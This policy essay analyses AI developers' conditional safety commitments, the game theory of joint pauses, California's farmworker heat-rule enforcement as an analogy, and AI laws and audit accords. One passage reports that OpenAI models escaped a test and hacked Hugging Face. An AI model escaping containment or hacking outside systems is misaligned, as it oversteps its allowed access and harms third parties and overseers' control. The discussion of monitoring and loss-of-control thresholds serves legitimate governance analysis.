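The comparison shows why a strong position helps, but a leader has to make the offer at some point. If it always waits because stopping would mean losing its lead, its credibility achieves nothing. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause might become the right decision and has described the circumstances in a private document. Until he publishes it, nobody else can tell whether those circumstances have arrived.

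Williams and Freund draw another conclusion from Anthropic's argument. They say a company that cannot solve the problem alone should push harder for rules that bind all companies, and they think Anthropic did less than its own reasoning required. They wrote this before the company's chief executive called for a legally backed slowdown later in 2026.

### A convenient conclusion

Anthropic's argument leads to the result that is best for its business, which is that it can keep developing and selling new models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but outsiders should expect better evidence for it than if it had led the company to give something up.

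Anthropic did accept some burdens by publishing the change and its reasons, and by promising to say openly when it is relying on a comparison with its rivals. But it makes that comparison itself, and it will often be able to find a less careful company. Mowshowitz expects it to use such companies as an excuse almost every time holding back would hurt it.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. If both companies continue for this reason, each is one of the competitors the other is worried about.

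### Two developers who watch each other

Conditional promises can sometimes get two competing developers to pause. Suppose developers A and B each have a model that has crossed a threshold. Both would rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone. They can make two kinds of promise. Under an exit clause, a developer pauses but may resume if it confirms that its rival is carrying on. Under an entry clause, a developer carries on but must pause once it has strong evidence that its rival has stopped.

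| Promises | Each can see what the other does | Neither can see what the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Both have an exit clause | Both pause | Both pause, unless one secretly resumes |
| Both have an entry clause | Both carry on | Both carry on |
| A has an exit clause, B an entry clause | Both pause, if A gives B time to respond | A pauses and B carries on |

When both developers' promises have exit clauses, both start out paused and neither sees a reason to resume. Neither pauses if both promises have entry clauses, because each developer waits for the other to stop first. This happens even though both want the same thing and can see exactly what the other is doing. They could solve this by agreeing to stop on the same day.

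In the mixed case, A has to pause first. If A checks on B immediately, it will find B still working and use its exit. B will then see A working and have no reason to pause. If A waits a month before checking, B has time to verify A's pause and join it. The same two promises can therefore keep both models back or release both, depending on how long A waits and how quickly B can get evidence of A's pause.

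When a developer can't tell what its rival is doing, an exit clause that requires confirmation keeps the developer paused, while an entry clause that requires strong evidence lets it carry on. The exit clause is safer for the public, but it exposes the developer to a rival that cheats in secret, and fear of that may stop companies from agreeing to it.

Mistakes can end a pause that both sides are keeping. Suppose that both have exit clauses, and that each checks on the other once a month with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it has resumed. One error is enough, because the developer that made it will resume and give the other a genuine reason to follow. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are still paused after a year, or 24 checks, is:

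0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29, or 29 per cent

If the chance of an error falls to 1 per cent, the figure rises to 79 per cent. Developers could catch many errors by publishing their evidence and giving the rival a few weeks to answer before they resume. OpenAI's conditions include confirmation and public acknowledgement, but no chance for the rival to reply.

Letting companies act on forecasts about rivals makes mistakes more likely. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause, a promise could lapse if a rival was "about to pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Company A might resume because it expects company B to be careless next month, and B might then resume because A has. If A was wrong about B, nobody would find out. OpenAI's requirement that the rival has already acted avoids this problem but delays the response to real danger.

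More rivals make a joint pause harder. If a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In the other 67 per cent of cases, at least one falls short, so Anthropic would not have to match the careful ones. OpenAI could also relax its own safeguards if it confirmed that a rival's were weak and met its other conditions. If a rival kept its safeguards secret, OpenAI would leave its own unchanged because it had confirmed nothing, while Anthropic would lack the evidence that triggers its duty to delay.

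### Matching the safest rival

Anthropic promises to adopt better safeguards when it sees them, which it calls "general upleveling". Under this promise, competition can raise a company's safeguards, whereas an exit clause lets competition lower them. Suppose that a company's safeguards are at 7 on the invented scale, and those of its three rivals are at 3, 6 and 9. With an exit clause like OpenAI's, the company may drop towards 3, while a promise to match the safest rival would commit it to reaching 9. If all four companies made that promise and were able to keep it, they would all end up at 9.

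Williams and Freund welcome this promise and encourage other companies to copy it. The promise is easier to keep than a pause because it applies only when a rival has already shown that the safeguard works and how much it costs. It also reduces the disadvantage of being careful, since a company that develops a better safeguard can expect others to take on the same expense.

The promise has limits for the same reasons. It covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, so it may not apply to the most expensive ones, which companies are most tempted to avoid. It also works only if the safest company reveals enough for others to copy, and some security measures work better when kept secret. Most importantly, it never requires more than the best rival already does. If a new danger required stronger safeguards than any company had, all of them could match the best one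 and still release dangerous models.

A company could combine the two by promising to pause until it has the safeguards it considers necessary, allowing itself an exit under strict conditions, and adopting any better safeguard a rival develops. Anthropic had the first two until February 2026, though its exit conditions were weaker than OpenAI's, which require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has since added the third and dropped the promise to pause, so it no longer needs the exit.

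## What enforcement changed in heat rules

Employers bound by a law can't exempt themselves when their rivals keep working. But a law that nobody enforces leaves them nearly as free as no law at all, because a grower who ignores it can undercut one who obeys. California is a good place to measure how much enforcement matters because it adopted an outdoor heat rule in 2005, enforced it more strongly some years later and then rewrote it, while its neighbours had no such rule.

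### California's rule and its first years

California adopted its heat rule as an emergency measure in 2005, after a heatwave killed four farmworkers that summer, and made it permanent in 2006. According to *Occupation and Environmental Heat-Associated Deaths in Maricopa County, Arizona*, employers had to supply enough fresh water for each worker to drink a quart (about a litre) an hour, and give workers access to shade. They also had to train staff and write down how they would comply. The rule was much milder than Qatar's because it did not require work to stop at any temperature.

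Heat deaths among California workers appeared to fall sharply at first. California Healthline's *New Workplace Rules Drive Drop in Heat-Related Deaths* (2007) reported that heat killed 12 workers in 2005, eight in 2006 and one by mid-September 2007. The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA (2012), later cited the fall in deaths since 2005 as proof that its enforcement had saved lives.

A before-and-after count can mislead because governments tend to adopt safety rules after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better even if the rule does nothing. The closest we can get to seeing what would have happened without the rule is to look at a similar place that didn't have one.

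### The comparison with neighbouring states

*California’s Heat Standard And Heat-Related Deaths Among Outdoor Workers* (Dean and McCallum, 2025) compared California with neighbouring states from 1999 to 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *New Analysis Provides More Evidence That Heat Standards Save Lives*, the data covered more than 6,000 deaths and 126 counties in California, Arizona, Nevada and Oregon.

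The method compares changes, not levels. Suppose that yearly deaths rise from 90 to 108 in California and from 100 to 180 next door. Deaths have grown by a factor of 1.2 in California and 1.8 in the other states:

1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67

Deaths in California have risen, but they are 33 per cent lower than if they had grown at the same rate as in neighbouring states. This comparison is valid only if they would otherwise have grown at that rate.

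Dean and McCallum estimated this ratio with a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than they would by chance alone, as heat deaths do when a heatwave arrives. They measured the uncertainty with a wild cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times, each time altering the errors within each group together. This accounts for the fact that counties in the same group aren't fully independent evidence, since they may share a heatwave or a change in how officials record deaths.

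Dean and McCallum found no decline in deaths relative to neighbouring states in 2005–09. Deaths were an estimated 33 per cent lower in 2010–14, after enforcement increased, and 51 per cent lower in 2015–20, after the state revised the rule. Neither later estimate was statistically significant by itself, but the effect was significant when they tested 2010–20 as a single period.

The data therefore support a relative fall in deaths after 2010 more strongly than they support any particular estimate of its size. The evidence that the effect grew from 33 to 51 per cent is weaker still. Safety+Health's *California heat standard revisions and enforcement prevented deaths* reported "at least 33% fewer" deaths, a firmer claim than the statistics support.

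The number of lives saved is also uncertain. Dean told Inside Climate News that California still had about 100 of these deaths a year in 2010–20 and that the stronger rule had saved about 34 lives a year, roughly a third of the deaths that still occurred. But if 100 deaths a year remained after a 33 per cent reduction, there would have been about 149 without the stronger rule, and it would have saved about 49 lives a year.

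### Why the neighbours matter so much

Deaths in California rose on average after 2010, as Dean acknowledges. They fell relative to other states because deaths rose very rapidly in Arizona and spiked in Oregon and Nevada. Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, had 233 of Arizona's deaths in 2020 alone. If Arizona's deaths rose for some reason unrelated to heat rules, this method would overstate the effect of California's rule.

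Hotter weather in the neighbouring states might explain the difference. Dean and McCallum (2025) tested this in an earlier version of *The Effect of Heat Standards on Deaths Related to Outdoor Work* by controlling for each county's average temperature and number of days above 90 °F (32 °C). The estimated effect of the 2015 revision fell from 43 to 30 per cent but remained significant. Weather may therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

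Other explanations are harder to exclude because only California had a heat rule in those years. Anything else that made outdoor work safer in California after 2010, such as a shift towards less dangerous jobs, would look like an effect of the rule. A study of ten states that adopted rules in different years could average out such coincidences. Five more states have adopted rules since 2022, too late for this study to measure their effects on deaths.

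### What counts as a heat death

The study's broad definition of a heat death is another reason for doubt. In the earlier version, Dean and McCallum counted deaths from exposure to heat and sunlight, and from vehicle accidents related to agriculture, construction and transportation. They identified the deaths by cause and county, and do not describe checking whether each person had been at work.

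It makes sense to include accidents because heat slows people's reactions, so a tractor driver may die in a crash that nobody records as a heat death. Insurance Journal's *Study Shows California Heat Standard Reduced Work Injuries on Hot Days* (2025) reports that heat illnesses make up only 20 to 25 per cent of the injuries attributable to heat. Dean argues that if the rule worked, deaths in such accidents should have fallen relative to the other states, though he does not claim that heat caused every crash in the data.

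Including crashes unrelated to heat would make a real effect harder to detect if their numbers followed the same trend in every state. If the trends differed between states, those crashes could hide a real effect or make one appear where there was none.

Recorded heat deaths can also mislead. In Maricopa County, the link between farm work and heat deaths was strongest among men aged 65 or over. *Occupation and Environmental Heat-Associated Deaths in Maricopa County, Arizona* suggests that a farming occupation may therefore be a marker of risk and not the cause of death. For example, shade in the fields would not have saved a retired farm labourer who died in an overheated home.

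Official counts are far smaller than the study's count of about 100 deaths a year in California. Cal/OSHA's *State OSHA Annual Report (SOAR) FY 2024* lists five confirmed deaths from outdoor heat at work between 2015 and 2018. EPA (2024) gives 986 worker deaths from heat exposure nationwide between 1992 and 2022. Official figures miss many cases because investigators may attribute a death to a heart attack or a fall. But if the rule saved 34 lives a year, nearly all of them must have been people whose deaths the agency would not have recognised as heat deaths.

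### Separating enforcement from the revision

Dean attributes the missing effect in 2005–09 to the rule's poor enforcement and loose wording. In the cases Cal/OSHA investigated in 2006, more than 80 per cent of the workplaces had not adequately described their emergency procedures, according to its *Heat Illness Memo 2006* (2007). From 2010, Inside Climate News reports, the state carried out more inspections, issued more citations (formal notices of a violation) and did more to educate employers and workers.

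Citation records only partly support this timeline. Safety Record's *29 CFR 3395*, which displays US Labor Department data, lists 96 heat citations in 2006, 575 in 2007 and 1,102 in 2009. The number fell to 895 in 2010 and 864 in 2011, when enforcement supposedly grew stronger, then passed 1,300 in 2012. Inspections were also increasing before 2010. Cal/OSHA carried out 1,018 in all of 2007, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Gauges Heat Illness Enforcement, Training Efforts* (2008), and 1,702 between January and late July 2009, according to ISHN.

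Fewer citations could mean that employers were behaving better. Cal/OSHA put compliance in agriculture at 76 per cent in 2011, its highest rate until then, and more than 35 per cent of the agency's inspections that year concerned heat. Even so, the United Farm Workers union sued the agency in 2012 for failing to enforce the heat rule, midway through the period that the study treats as one of stronger enforcement.

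Averages over the study's three periods fit its account better than the yearly figures do.

| Period | Changes to the rule | Average heat citations a year | Estimated deaths relative to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–09 | Adopted in 2005, permanent from 2006 | 567 | No decline |
| 2010–14 | Extra duties at 95 °F (35 °C), added in 2010 | 1,242 | 33% fewer |
| 2015–20 | Clearer and wider duties, added in 2015 | 1,789 | 51% fewer |

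The estimated effect grew as citations rose, but the rule also became stricter. The duties added in 2010 included observing workers and closely supervising new ones in high heat (Cal/OSHA 2012), so the results for the second period don't show the effect of enforcement alone. The results for the third period don't show the effect of the revision alone either, because the average number of citations was 44 per cent higher than in the second.

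The two versions of Dean and McCallum's paper differ on how much of the improvement came before the 2015 revision. In the earlier version, they examined the five years before and after each form of the rule and did not estimate the effect of increased enforcement separately. They found that the original rule had made practically no difference (p = 0.77, so chance alone would often produce a result at least that large). They attributed the improvement to the 2015 revision, which they estimated had cut deaths by 43 per cent. In the published version, most of the improvement had come by 2014. The later change from 33 to 51 per cent below the expected level is a further fall in deaths of 27 per cent (0.49 / 0.67 = 0.73).

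Enforcement and clearer rules may also depend on each other, in which case no study could separate their effects. Michigan Public's *A California study has lessons for efforts to protect workers* (2026) reports that inspectors sometimes found undrinkable water at sites where employers had nominally provided water. The 2015 text required water to be "fresh, pure, suitably cool" and free. It also required shade once the temperature reached 80 °F (27 °C), with room for everyone on a break. This is easier to enforce than a requirement for "access to shade", which an employer can argue a single tree provides, because an inspector can count the workers and the places in the shade.

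The revision also gave workers five-minute rests whenever they felt overheated, and farmworkers a compulsory ten-minute break every two hours above 95 °F.

### Fines and stop orders

Larger fines do not explain the improvement. According to Safety Record, the average penalty for a heat citation fell from about $680 in 2005–09 to about $440 in 2010–14, when deaths also fell relative to the neighbouring states. The average penalty then rose to about $790 in 2015–20. These are the latest recorded amounts, so they include many reductions that employers won after the original citation.

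Obeying the rule can cost more than even the highest of these average fines. Suppose a crew of 20 takes three extra ten-minute breaks on a hot day, which adds up to ten hours of labour. At an assumed wage of $12 an hour, the breaks cost $120 a day, or $840 over seven hot days. A grower who skipped them all and was certain to be fined once would still save money. If inspectors caught only one such grower in ten, the expected fine would be $79, less than the cost of a single day's breaks.

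NRDC's *California Lessons for Federal & State Workplace Heat Rules* found that repeat offenders seldom paid the higher penalties they should have. The environmental group analysed more than 16,000 heat citations issued between January 2005 and May 2021. Of the 15 establishments with the most citations, 13 had at most one for a repeat violation. The delivery company UPS had 41 heat citations, only one of them for a repeat violation. Cal/OSHA also reduced penalties steeply, sometimes to nothing.

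A stop order, which halts work until the employer corrects a fault, costs much more. In June 2011 Cal/OSHA shut down a grower's operations because he had not provided shade when the temperature reached 105 °F (41 °C) before noon (Cal/OSHA, 2011). If a crew of 20 loses one eight-hour day, the employer loses 160 hours of labour, 16 times as much as the breaks would have taken, and fruit may spoil. Qatar's inspectors used the same power when they closed 310 worksites for breaking the midday ban.

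Stop orders also prevent an employer from simply paying a fine and carrying on. California keeps a site closed until the employer shows that the danger is under control, so the quickest way back to work is to put up the shade. But an inspector has to be there to give the order, and one well-publicised closure doesn't show how often that happens. Qatar's closures show that its inspectors were willing to act, but not that employers obeyed the ban afterwards or that fewer workers fell ill.

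Supervisors can also face criminal charges. In 2008 María Isavel Vásquez Jiménez, a pregnant 17-year-old, collapsed in a vineyard on her second day at work and later died. Two farm supervisors were charged with involuntary manslaughter but received community service and probation under a plea deal, according to Safety+Health's *Golden standard*. Although these sentences were light, a manager may fear prosecution far more than a fine the company pays.

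Employers may also have complied because they expected inspectors to come. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told Inside Climate News that many farm employers had heard about citations elsewhere and decided to provide water, shade and rest. If he is right, each inspection affected many more farms than the one inspected, which would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of obeying. The study can't confirm this because it measured deaths, not growers' expectations.

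### California's weaker enforcement since 2017

California then let much of this enforcement lapse. Los Angeles Times' *California cuts back on safety enforcement as farmworkers toil in extreme heat* (2024) gives the agency's figures:

| | 2017 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor heat inspections | 4,150 | 2,929 | −29% |
| Violations cited | 1,996 | 1,130 | −43% |
| Outreach efforts | 1,805 | 308 | −83% |

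Inspectors cited 48 violations for every 100 inspections in 2017 and 39 in 2023. Employers might have complied better, or inspectors might have looked less carefully. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because the agency was short of staff. In June 2024, 37 per cent of the posts in its enforcement bureau were vacant. That year, reporters saw people working without shade in several counties, including a Kern County grape field at 108 °F (42 °C).

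*The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (California State Auditor, 2025) supports the staffing explanation. Nearly all of the 24 regional and district managers the auditors interviewed said that with enough staff they would have inspected more workplaces, and more thoroughly. The auditors also reviewed 60 case files on all kinds of hazard, not just heat. They questioned Cal/OSHA's reasons for not inspecting in nine of 30 complaints that it had left uninspected. Inspection files often lacked evidence that the employer had fixed the problem. The agency fined one employer $21,000 over a worker's death, when it might have been able to fine it nearly twice as much.

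In the 2023–24 fiscal year, the agency answered 82 per cent of complaints with a letter asking the employer to investigate, according to ISHN (2026). A letter is a poor way to check on shade and rest, since the employer who may have withheld them writes the reply. Yet NRDC found that complaints led to close to 40 per cent of the heat violations discovered in unplanned inspections.

Cal/OSHA's own figures are more favourable, partly because it set a low inspection target. It carried out 3,164 outdoor heat inspections in the 2024 federal fiscal year, well above its goal of 2,300 but almost a quarter below the 2017 total. Employers had corrected 85 per cent of the heat violations they weren't contesting, short of the agency's 95 per cent goal.

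Staffing has since improved somewhat. The agency told Inside Climate News that 71 of its 280 field inspector posts, or 25 per cent, were vacant at the end of September 2025. Inspections and violations for all hazards rose significantly that year, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Inspections and Violations Up Significantly in 2025 over 2024* (2026). But heat citations fell slightly. Safety Record lists 1,100 for 2024 and 1,060 for 2025, little more than half the number in 2018.

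This decline could test Dean and McCallum's conclusion. Their data end in 2020, and if enforcement was saving lives, California's advantage over its neighbours should have shrunk since then. But Oregon and Nevada have since adopted heat rules of their own. Only Arizona could still serve as a comparison without a rule, but its deaths had been rising unusually fast.

### Other studies and the federal programme

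Research on injuries is consistent with the study of deaths. The Workers Compensation Research Institute found that California's rule reduced injuries on hot days in exposed occupations such as construction, farming and transport, Insurance Journal reports. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers have more cases to study. Comparing hot days with milder ones also helps separate the rule's effect from a general improvement in safety, which should reduce injuries in any weather.

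Barrak Alahmad of Harvard University led a nationwide analysis that found lower rates of heat-related injury in states with heat rules than in states without them. Another study found fewer compensation claims. Michigan Public reports that the studies used different data and methods, which makes it less likely that one flawed dataset explains all the results. States that adopt heat rules may still differ from the others in many ways, such as having stronger unions or more cautious employers. Alahmad says researchers don't yet know which parts of the rules are most effective.

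The United States has no federal heat rule, and OSHA is now under less pressure to inspect workplaces for heat hazards. The agency can still act under its general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and it still has a special programme for heat inspections. In April 2026 the Trump administration removed the programme's inspection targets, according to *Extreme Heat is Killing America’s Workers* (2026), a Groundwork Collaborative report by Dean and McCallum that argues for a strong federal rule. Labour leaders said this replaced active oversight with voluntary compliance.

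Cal/OSHA easily met its goal of 2,300 inspections, which shows that a target doesn't guarantee careful inspections, but without one it is harder for outsiders to notice when an agency cuts back. Dean fears that even if the stalled federal heat rule took effect, it would not protect workers without the kind of enforcement California began in 2010. On his evidence, a state with a heat rule but few inspections had no fewer worker deaths, relative to neighbouring states, than it would have had without the rule.

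## Laws, audits and outside reviews of AI thresholds

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, no law required the company to follow it. By December 2026, California could fine a large AI company for ignoring its own framework, and New York was due to gain the same power within weeks. The European Union could order a dangerous model off its market. Six companies had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Of these, only the European rules can force a company to hold back a model on safety grounds when its own framework would allow it to proceed.

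| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Signed September 2026 |
| Trigger | Computing power and revenue | The same | Computing power, or a decision by the Commission | A company's signature |
| Who judges | The company; the Attorney General may sue | The company; the Attorney General may sue | The company, then the Commission | The company, its auditor and its board |
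| What must follow | Publish a framework and follow it | The same | Assess and reduce the risk; signatories of the Code go ahead only if it is acceptable | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | None |
| Must the company stop? | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | No |
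| May it rewrite its framework? | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but the Act's duties remain | The accord doesn't address this |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier models", which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or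 user's control.

Computing power and revenue are easier to measure than capability, so there should be little dispute about which companies must publish a framework. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company defines its thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but sets no minimum standard for any threshold. The law requires a company to do what its framework promises, whether that is halting at a certain level or only running more tests. A similar heat law would make every building company post and obey a limit, but would let the company set it as high as 40 °C WBGT.

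SB 53 also lets a company change its framework. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change, but nobody has to approve the justification. Under a heat law with the same clause, the manager who raised his limit on Monday to meet Friday's deadline could wait to justify the change until after the floor was finished. A prosecutor might argue that the old framework binds a company until it publishes the new one, and SB 53 doesn't clearly settle the point. Anthropic has set itself a stricter publication deadline, the day a change takes effect.

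SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to breach a threshold but leaves it free to redefine one. It is less clear whether a company breaks the law when it bends a threshold by interpreting it loosely. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company did less than its framework required, which would be harder if the framework was vague. This gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, although their frameworks must still address thresholds.

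The law's reporting duties make secret exceptions riskier. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

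Employees can supply evidence that the company leaves out. A company may not punish staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, workers in Qatar may stop work as well as complain, and these employees have no similar right to stop.

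SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek a penalty and gives the state no power to halt training or block a release. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay that would have given the small AI-auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

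### Which document the law enforces

Some companies now keep their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. OpenAI's promise to halt at the "Critical" level is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company said remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and says the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks".

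The separation has a practical justification because the laws and the companies define catastrophe differently. Anthropic's policy addresses dangers such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 applies to incidents that harm a little over 50 people. But if only the compliance document is binding, a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating its duty to follow its framework. The Attorney General could argue that SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which would also describe the voluntary policies. Unless a court adopts that reading, a promise to pause is more secure in the compliance document than in the better-known voluntary policy.

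### Complaints against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, which had already accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that the company had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 suits complaints of this kind because outsiders can easily see when a document is missing.

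OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Under the law, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Late amendments to the bill had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that do actual harm. Heat rules drafted this way would require a report when a worker collapsed, but not when a whole crew worked above the limit and nobody was hurt.

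California's Attorney General nonetheless announced a formal investigation into the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to produce evidence but is not a finding that the company broke the law. The investigation could still reveal more about how OpenAI tests its models than the company would have chosen to publish.

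OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026). The request would fit a company held back mainly by competition, but OpenAI also had reason to look cooperative after a recent embarrassing failure.

### New York's RAISE Act

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already borrowed much of the law's text for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

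The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's limits for computing power and revenue. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish and follow a framework and lets them rewrite it. A few terms are stricter. The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive these reports and can write further rules, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

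One section of the law resembles a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office will know which companies to watch, but it can't refuse permission on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

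New York's amended RAISE Act omits two stronger provisions from earlier versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the version signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit with a published summary. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025, S. 6953-B, also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban would have been a real stop rule, because a company could not have escaped it by rewriting its own framework. But nobody could have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable.

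Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that separate state laws conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. A federal law could strengthen these rules by covering every state, or remove them, as Texas and Florida did with local heat rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California has also barred its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk.

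### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act imposes these duties, so a company cannot remove them by editing its own policy.

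The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that year, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as restricting the model or withholding it from the market.

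This is the closest existing law comes to a stop-work rule for AI, although the company still sets the levels and makes the first judgment. The company may also revise its framework, but it must explain the changes and give the new version to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, within five business days. In California, the company has 30 days to publish a change, and no official is responsible for reviewing it.

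The Commission can also overrule the company. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be 3 per cent of turnover, or €1.5 billion.

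However, a withdrawal order applies only to the EU market. A company that received one could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere, much as a contractor could move his crew to a site outside an inspector's district. If the danger is that someone uses the model to make a weapon, the order would give Europeans only limited protection while the model remained on sale in the rest of the world.

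### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

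The accord contains no capability threshold at which a company must act differently. If an auditor reported that the controls had failed, the board would be expected to have them repaired, but the accord would not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

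In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House also said that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

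The AI company will write the minimum standards itself, and an auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for them. The company also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again. This is similar to a builder choosing its own heat inspector and writing the inspector's checklist. The builder could still learn from the inspection that a thermometer was broken, but workers would have less reason to trust a favourable report.

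The accord does have one advantage over a promise made alone. Six competitors have accepted the same deadlines, so none of them loses ground to the others. The same was true when South Korea's ten largest builders stopped work together, although an audit takes far less of a company's time than a pause.

A separate voluntary scheme lets the government examine models before their release. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, the consultant and blogger Goryachev (2026) writes that a June 2026 executive order lets companies submit advanced models for up to 30 days of testing, and that the scheme uses a classified threshold. Secrecy may keep dangerous details from attackers, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a model crossed the threshold and how the company responded.

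### Anthropic's terms for outside review

Anthropic has set out more detailed terms for outside review than the accord requires. The company must have at least one outsider examine a risk report when the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object.

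If a report meets only one of these conditions, Anthropic need not arrange a review on its own initiative. But the Trust has been able to request a review of any report since April 2026, according to the company's change log. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in the company, or relatives, partners or housemates who work there. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The White House's published deadlines contain no such conditions for the auditors that companies must hire by the end of December.

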